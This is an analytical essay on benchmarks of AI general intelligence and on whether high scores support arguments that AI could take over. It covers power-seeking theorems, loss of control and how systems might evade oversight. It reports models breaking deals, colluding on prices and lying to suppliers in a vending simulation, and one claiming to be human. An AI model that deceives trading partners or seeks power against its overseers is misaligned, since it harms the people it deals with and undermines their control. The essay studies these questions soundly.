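- *Random* acts at random.
- *Freq* usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores its observations.
- *Q(0)* is a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each situation.
- *Q(λ)* also uses each new reward to correct the entries for earlier situations.
- *HLQ(λ)* does the same, but adjusts its own learning rate.
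- *MC-AIXI* approximates AIXI. It learns to predict from its recent history and plans by simulating many possible futures.

In episodes of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in this order. Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled environments per test, though fewer for MC-AIXI because it is slow, and they tuned the learning agents' settings for the best results. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the others kept their order. Attempts to make MC-AIXI do equally well in short episodes failed. Episode length can therefore affect which agent is rated most intelligent.

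The results were much the same with 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5, and with the reward and the observation in reverse order. MC-AIXI consistently scored higher when it simulated more futures, but increasing its memory depth beyond eight did not seem to help.

But all these variants use the same language. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have tried only one reference machine, though they find it somewhat encouraging that it gave sensible results. Their ranking supports the claim that the score correlates with general learning ability among simple algorithms designed for rewards of this kind. It can't show how people would score, or how well the agents would do at anything outside the sampled programs.

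### People against a learning algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a Q-learning agent the same test, a simplified, non-adaptive version of the anytime test.

Each exercise has between three and nine coloured squares, and the player can move only between certain squares. Two other figures, Good and Evil, repeat the same fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards on the squares it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The player sees both figures but has to work out which is which. The exercises range from 20 steps with three squares to 80 steps with nine, and total 350 steps. Random play earns zero on average, and the highest possible average is 1.

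Twenty students and staff from a university department each took one test of seven exercises, and Q-learning took the same 20 tests. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of 20 could be too small to detect a real advantage, but probably not a large one, because the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.05 for people's average minus Q-learning's.

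This result counts against the test because we already know that people are more capable than Q-learning. Q-learning fills in a table of numbers and has no concept of a square or a figure, while the people who took the test can teach courses and write papers. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. A test that doesn't separate the two is missing most of what makes people more capable. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a test can work for people alone, or for machines alone, and still be useless for comparing them on one scale. Ordinary IQ tests have the same problem, since other researchers had already written fairly simple programs that score well on them.

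Q-learning had an advantage over the people, who had not practiced beforehand. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and kept the best one. This makes the tie less surprising, but the test is still flawed, because no one can tell from the score alone how much of an agent's performance comes from preparation for these particular environments.

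A companion study suggests that such environments require little skill. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) included a "trivial follower", which steps onto Good's square whenever it can reach it and otherwise moves at random. In one environment with eight squares, the follower averaged nearly 0.5 over 10,000 steps, while Q-learning eventually reached about 0.625. People scored about half as much as the follower, although their exercises were different and much shorter.

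Legg and Veness suspect that learning algorithms are well suited to the simple random patterns in the test used for the human comparison. They also object that the test doesn't draw its environments from a full programming language, so they think it departs a long way from universal intelligence. The result is therefore evidence against that simplified test, and only indirectly against the definition of universal intelligence. People did not take the BF test in either study.

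Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that harder or longer exercises would have put people ahead of Q-learning. People already found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, and Q-learning benefits from extra time. They instead blame the choice of environments. Good and Evil never respond to the player, so the player can't outwit them or win them over. The researchers think a universal distribution favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction impossible even in environments of high complexity. They want more weight on environments that react to the player and that reward social skills and knowledge built up over time. The Darwin-Wallace distribution, which several of them helped to propose in the same year, has a similar aim. It is plausible that people would pull ahead in such environments, but this experiment didn't test it.

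### Finding the shortest program

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a sequence of numbers, and the model has to write the shortest program that prints it. A perfect score would require finding K for every sequence. The sequences include short stretches of recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, along with artificial sequences generated by random programs. These programs combine operations such as counting up, repeating, reversing and interleaving lists, and shorter programs are more likely to be generated.

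OpenAI's GPT-4o did best among the general models. It wrote a correct program for 44.7% of the artificial sequences, 50.3% of the DNA and 54.2% of the text. Even its correct programs took up more space than the output of gzip, a standard compression tool. The researchers read a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. Over 95% of those for natural data merely copied out the sequence, compared with 20% for artificial data. The scores on DNA and text therefore reflect careful copying more than finding patterns.

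Yoran and colleagues also trained models on a million artificial programs and their outputs. The best model solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, and its correct programs took up about 56% as much space as gzip's output. It solved at most 0.1% of natural sequences of 128 bytes. Training on more artificial programs helped with very short audio clips, but the benefit faded as the clips grew longer.

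This seems to conflict with the experiments of Bloem and of Cowsik and colleagues, where training on artificial programs improved prediction of natural text. The scoring explains part of the difference. A predictor gets some credit for every regularity it picks up, but here the program must reproduce all 128 bytes exactly, including noise that no short program can generate. Even so, the trained model has nearly mastered a set of simple programs and can do almost nothing with data from our world. The models tested date from 2024, so GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now, but the narrowly trained model is a good counterexample regardless of what later systems can do.

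### Games that people find easy

A task that is simple to describe can be hard for people. A short program prints the digits of pi, but hardly anyone could continue the sequence from its thousandth digit. Other tasks are easy for people but harder to describe. People see at a glance that one object is inside another, but a program has to define what an object is.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games chosen because people can solve them (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games draw on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that pursue goals, and they avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers keep it only if at least two finish every level on their first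 encounter. A game can therefore count as "easy for humans" even if most testers don't finish it, though six or more people finished many of the games.

Each game would have negligible weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. It has at least six levels and several interacting rules, so its shortest program is surely much longer than that of the blank-screen alternating game. The designers do use program length, but to keep the games distinct. They treat two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

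The score measures efficiency. For each level, it divides a strong human player's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. An AI that needed ten times as many actions would get 1%, but official runs stop at five times the human number, so any completed level earns about 4% or more. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have failed to get past the first level or two of most games.

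The scores then rose quickly. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The version of GPT-6 called Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did so by turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules in its own shorthand, which it used to track the game and plan its moves.

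Memory accounts for some of the improvement. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and summarise older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. GPT-6 Astra similarly scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from a setup that preserved reasoning, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Legg and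 Hutter's table-keeping agent likewise needed a longer memory to learn the alternating game.

A good score on these games can also come from specialised preparation. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a *harness*, a surrounding program that researchers had designed with a few of the public games in mind. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-competition award to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open model that treats each game as a coding problem. Faisal reports that the team later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 5.5 has almost the same score in ARC Prize's results, 72.44%, but this is no reason to expect the two systems to be equally useful for other work.

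Success on one abstract test doesn't reliably carry over to another, even when both have the same designers. Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles with worked examples, but only 2.55% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles has inflated scores on its two older benchmarks, so it designed ARC-AGI-3's private games to differ from the public ones.

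### The same models at practical work

Some of the models that took these tests have also attempted paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project, such as an architectural design, a video or a data analysis. Human judges compare the result with a paid professional's work and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI and judged them by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-5.5's score on the games comes from ARC Prize's figures, as relayed by the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

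| Model | Abstract puzzles or games | Practical work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 | 6.3% of freelance projects |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 | 15.8% of freelance projects |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 | Below Epoch AI's employee standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Below Epoch AI's employee standard |

The scores of 0.43% on the games and 6.3% on the projects are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Compared with people, though, models have clearly been better at one kind of task than the other, and which one has changed. GPT-5.5 could do a few freelance projects to a professional standard but failed almost completely at games that members of the public finish, often within minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced new mathematics but played the games poorly, fits the same pattern. By November, the leading models played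 the games about as efficiently as strong human players, but they still fell short of what one employer expects of its staff.

Agents have also improved at practical work. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance projects, and Fable 5 has since completed 15.8%. The remaining gap between the games and practical work may be due as much to difficulty as to the games' abstractness. The freelance projects and Epoch AI's tasks require trained professionals, while the games require no training. A fairer comparison would use abstract games that take experts days to solve, or office tasks that anyone could finish in a few minutes.

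There is also some sign that the two abilities go together among current models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, although it calls the model bad at software engineering. The same model has the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But because that score is 100%, ARC-AGI-3 can't measure any further progress, including progress on whatever the model still lacks for Epoch AI's work.

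## Which abilities do AI takeover arguments require?

The *takeover premise* is the claim in an AI risk argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI could take control from people. Doing so would be far harder than playing abstract games or doing paid office work. Whether a high score supports the premise depends on which abilities a takeover would need.

Takeover is only one way for people to lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust, from active loss, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. It focuses on systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose some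 control to AI far below superintelligence. For example, a town council loses a little control when it lets a mediocre program allocate its housing. These other risks would remain even if the takeover premise were false.

### What the main arguments assume

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter strategically: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI able to improve its own intelligence could use that ability to gain the others.

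The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), focuses on systems that meet three conditions. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument and gives examples of these tasks, including scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

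A program that designs better drugs than any chemist might meet the first condition but not the other two. Carlsmith doesn't require skill at everything, and he allows many smaller systems to provide the capabilities together. He also notes that the skills that bring power can change dramatically with society and technology. For example, skill at breaking into computers would have been useless in 1900.

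In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a more general idea, describing intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. An AI that could steer our world well enough, against opposition, would have whatever abilities a takeover needs. Legg and Hutter's value also measures steering, but their score averages that value over all computable worlds.

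Some versions of the argument rely heavily on persuasion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which a superintelligence would understand people so well that being able to send emails would be enough to give it vast power. The survey also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. If he is right, a system could have one of the most important abilities for a takeover without a very high score for general intelligence.

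### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. Together, the premises are meant to show that a superintelligence could pursue goals disastrous for people, and that nobody could stop it.

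Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own but think "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on goals. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They classify Legg and Hutter's definition and AIXI as instrumental.

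Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that getting more computing power or killing its opponent would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could widen its view that far wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess is worth killing for.

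Häggström replies that being able to consider an idea is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as we can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the answer may be no. All its reasoning about bribes, power supplies and opponents serves the goal of winning, so instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström allows that Müller and Cannon's objection could still hold if there are objective moral truths, because a superintelligence might discover them and change its goals.

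A formal measure removes the ambiguity, because universal intelligence can stand in for "intelligence" throughout. The argument then has three parts:

1. People will build AI systems with very high universal intelligence.
2. Such a system could take control from people.
3. Such a system could have almost any goal.

The third part fits the measure well. AIXI pursues whatever reward its environment provides and cannot revise it. A system that refused to harm people could also score highly, since it would lose rewards only in environments that contain people, and these probably have very little weight. The score therefore provides almost no information about whether a system would try to take over.

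The second part contains the *bridge premise*, the claim that high measured intelligence brings the abilities a takeover would need. The definition gives it some support, because a chess program can't get a high score and an agent that does well across many environments must work out what kind of problem it faces. But AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world, as Genewein and colleagues point out. It can learn that some events end all reward, but not that it is a program running on a computer that someone could switch off. Replacing a vague word with a number therefore makes the argument consistent, but doesn't show that agents with higher scores have more power.

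### Chalmers's correlation

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how to make a related argument without the word "intelligence". The argument requires a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, such that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. It also requires a capacity H that we care about and that grows with G. His examples of capacities we care about include doing science, bringing about world peace and taking over the world.

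Chalmers requires only *loose tracking*, meaning that for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system of some suitable type has at least that much H. His argument also works if G brings the ability to *build* systems with H, since an AI that couldn't take over might still be able to design one that could.

Here G is the universal intelligence score and H is the ability to take over. Because the score has a maximum, loose tracking would mean that every system of the chosen type that scores close enough to the maximum has H. This fails if the type includes all possible agents, because sabotaged versions of AIXI can score as close to AIXI as we like, and some of them would start acting at random in our world. The bridge premise must therefore cover a narrower type, such as systems that companies train to be useful, and it needs evidence about that type.

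Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations a "substantive open question". He warns, for example, that a measure of intelligence might track calculation well and wisdom poorly. Still, he suspects that enough important abilities would grow together to make an intelligence explosion matter. He also notes that *defeaters*, such as a shortage of resources, could stop a system from using a capacity it has.

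### Planning

Universal intelligence tests planning more directly than the other abilities. The slide game rewards looking two rounds ahead, and other short programs require much longer plans. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, but going from ten to twenty adds very little to the program's length. A single puzzle like this may still have too little weight to affect the score much, but it has far more weight than a world with people in it.

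A takeover plan would also have to account for people noticing it and responding. Universal intelligence includes environments where opponents notice and respond to plans, but it gives a tiny weight to an environment with any particular set of realistic opponents.

Strategic awareness depends largely on knowledge. A newly started AIXI doesn't know that banks, armies or software companies exist. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* adds a fourth precondition to Carlsmith's three, which is that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Universal intelligence measures how well an agent performs while it learns such facts, not how many it knows at the start.

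### Persuasion

The simplest environments don't test persuasion, because they contain no one to persuade. A slightly longer program could include a character that hands over a reward after the right sequence of signals, but finding that sequence is more like guessing a password than changing someone's mind. Real persuasion needs a listener with beliefs and wishes, who may suspect a trick or ask a friend for advice. Universal intelligence covers environments with such listeners, but again each has a tiny weight.

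Much of a persuader's success also comes from things other than skill. A message from a familiar colleague may work where the same words from a stranger would not. The persuader needs a way to reach people who can deliver what it wants. Convincing a junior clerk to approve a weapons order achieves nothing if a minister must sign it. Some decisions take months, however good the argument is.

### Acquiring resources

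A simple program can test whether an agent invests. Suppose a stock starts at one unit and doubles in each round that the agent leaves it alone, up to nine times, and the agent can cash it in only once. An agent that waits until the end gets 512 times as much as one that cashes it in immediately. The test rewards patience and some understanding of growth, but nobody else in the game owns the stock, competes for it or tries to stop the agent from taking it.

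Almost everything useful already has an owner. To get more computers, an AI system would have to earn money, persuade someone to provide them, or break in. Each of these depends partly on access, such as a bank account, a network connection, or a password. A mediocre system with a company's administrator passwords may be able to take more than a brilliant one on a disconnected machine. Even an AI with unlimited money would have to wait for workers or robots to build a data centre.

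### Do resources help with most goals?

One argument tries to connect intelligence and resource acquisition more closely. Money, computing power and survival help with nearly any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent should pursue them whatever its final goal. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of it for finite Markov decision processes, which are environments with a limited number of states where the agent can always see which state it is in.

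The proof counts the possible goals. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle in one of two other states. It then collects the reward of its final state forever. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. If there were 999 states to settle in instead of two, being off would be best in only one in 1,000 assignments.

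Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s, for an agent that multiplies rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay in a state or move from it in one step to any of eight others and stay there, that state has a power of 9/10, provided the agent cares equally about all future steps.

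These theorems are about incentives, and even their claims about incentives have limits. They give equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, while designers choose rewards on purpose. Universal intelligence doesn't weight them equally either. "Give a reward for being off" is a short rule, so it may get more weight than many rules for staying on. The theorems also require the agent to care enough about the distant future. If it cares only about the next reward and the rewards are random, a move that keeps its options open is no more likely to be best than one that closes them off.

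Seeking power can also be the worse choice for most goals, because POWER is an average over goals. Suppose a safe route yields 0.5 for every goal, while a route with more options yields 0.4 for 60% of goals and 1 for the rest. The second route has the higher average, 0.64, but the first is better for 60% of goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the less powerful route is better for most goals, so their main results require particular symmetries between the options.

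They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They add that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

Real systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many agents that don't always choose the best action. The extended results depend on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect it to other outcomes. If it can, and if many more outcomes involve staying on than being off, most goals lead the agent to stay on.

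Neither paper shows that an agent *can* get the resources. The theorems take as given which states the agent can reach, and Turner and colleagues expect an agent to stop people from switching it off "if physically possible". For universal intelligence, it follows at most that an agent that does well in an environment will acquire resources there if they are within reach and bring it more reward. The bridge premise still has to establish that a high scorer does well in our particular environment.

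### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the bridge premise more directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world around us. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence, and that the idea of superintelligence fails once we separate capability from power. In a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Institutions can also add limits, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and permissions that give a system only the access its task needs.

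Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at every relevant skill. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These skills are close to predicting and steering, the two kinds of work in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. The blogger Scott Alexander replies that evolution never pushed people towards the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI should be compared with trained teams that use computers, and that AI will improve those teams too.

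They argue that some uncertainty in forecasting is unavoidable. Suppose the best available evidence makes an event 70% likely. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a forecast of 60%, so even perfect use of the evidence gives only a small advantage here. Small advantages can add up, though. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, equal bets will come out ahead about 98% of the time. A takeover attempt may offer far fewer chances for a small advantage to add up.

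Other critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with ordinary tools. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* (2026), for example, objects that AI isn't merely a tool that stays under control. This matters for external limits because many of them consist of people and software. Guards, administrators and regulators can be deceived, and permission systems can have flaws. A system with superhuman skill at persuasion or hacking might therefore use a little access to gain much more. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will have AI systems too, so skill on one side doesn't settle who wins. The disagreement is partly about how many safeguards a skilled system could get past, and how soon people would notice.

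Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation, which an AI could not overcome by persuading people. Some of these limits are very loose. For example, erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, but one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits.

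Their limits on time and information seem more important for a takeover. Experiments on living things, economies and societies run in real time when no simulation is accurate enough. If a project needs 40 days of thinking and then 60 days of waiting for results, it would still take 60 days even if the thinking were instant. Moving and building things also takes time, energy and materials. Measurements have limited precision, and an agent may not be able to observe what it needs to know, which limits prediction and control.

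A plan can fail because of events nobody could have foreseen. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of failing this way, the whole plan succeeds only 36% of the time, however clever the planner is. If the planner can retry each failed step once, the figure rises to 95%. Unforeseeable events therefore matter most when a failed step alerts people who can prevent a second attempt.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that such limits rarely show whether a particular achievement is possible. Human dictators have seized power under the same limits, so the limits don't rule it out. But those dictators had soldiers and officials who obeyed them, and an AI system would have to win that kind of help or manage without it.

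## Do more capable AI systems plan and acquire resources better?

The bridge premise needs evidence about the systems companies actually train. If it holds for them, models with higher general scores should also carry out longer plans and gain more money or access. Testing this requires a general score for each model and separate results on planning and on gaining resources.

### A general score for real models

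The most convenient proxy for general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Not all models are tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other using models that were tested on several of them.

The method comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

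1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below it should score 12%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all known results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

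Unlike universal intelligence, the ECI in effect averages over tests that people chose because they cared about the results, and it gives a model full credit for what it learned beforehand. A close link between the ECI and earning money would therefore show only that a score already weighted towards human concerns predicts success in human affairs.

Lewis (2026) also argues, in *General capability*, that a point on such a scale doesn't always stand for the same amount of improvement. If so, the index can rank two models but can't tell us how much better one is. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both, so the post uses four abilities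 instead. One number may still be enough for comparing models with one another.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, directly measures how well AI agents make money by having them run a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of the test, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Its score is the average over five of these year-long runs. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, or more than $60,000 in total.

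Newer models have generally earned more. Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 then beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, as Futurism reported. In the latest contest, in summer 2026, three models ran competing machines on the same busy street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The three models shared customers, so this sum isn't directly comparable with the $60,000.

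Some of the money came from dishonesty. GPT-5.6 Sol talked its rivals into a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers. Outside a simulation, a company that fixes prices can face prosecution, and a supplier who catches a customer lying may stop delivering. The same strategy could therefore earn less in a real market, or it could earn more for a while if nobody found out.

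The contest had only three models, so it provides little evidence about the correlation with general scores. Even if they had finished in exactly the order of their ECI scores, that order would occur by chance one time in six.

Real shops have been harder to run. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It handled suppliers and customer requests but lost money. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic published the second phase in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop was making a profit by then, but that the agent still ran into legal problems and customers could still manipulate it.

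IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles together in the second phase, so nobody can say how much the stronger model contributed to the apparent gain in resources. The tools alone could have helped, just as a stock list helps a person keep better accounts.

Futurism describes a less successful shop in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Simulated suppliers may be dishonest, but office workers who enjoy tricking the shopkeeper are probably closer to the opposition an AI system seeking power would meet.

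These agents also depended on help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but paid Andon Labs a fee for physical tasks such as restocking. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of employees. One offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the seller, another Claude agent, responded enthusiastically. Bargaining like this is quite different from taking resources from an owner who wants to keep them.

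### Longer tasks

Running a shop takes many small decisions, each of which the agent can correct later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a single connected task can be before agents start to fail. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete on half its attempts. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as human time rises.

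A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than succeeding half the time at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These task lengths are the time people need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

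The horizons have grown quickly. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. In May 2026, METR still warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

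Statistical checks support the trend more than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since systematic errors as large as the differences between individual testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

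Time horizons also show the clearest link with general scores. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on both the horizons and the ECI became about twice as fast in early 2024, and some forecasters use ECI scores to estimate horizons. The two measures agree partly because they test overlapping skills. The ECI includes software benchmarks, and METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

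The link is much weaker for work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported on how the company's researchers use agents, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the results. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. The overall success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tests.

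Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizons that forecasters derive from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios are right, general scores greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks a model can handle.

Some of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR's professionals start without any knowledge of the project, like new hires, so they need longer than someone who works on it every day. A job that takes a newcomer ten hours might take an employee two, so the same success by an AI would count as a ten-hour horizon at METR and a two-hour one at OpenAI. That could explain a factor of five, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a factor of 33. METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks and when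 people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

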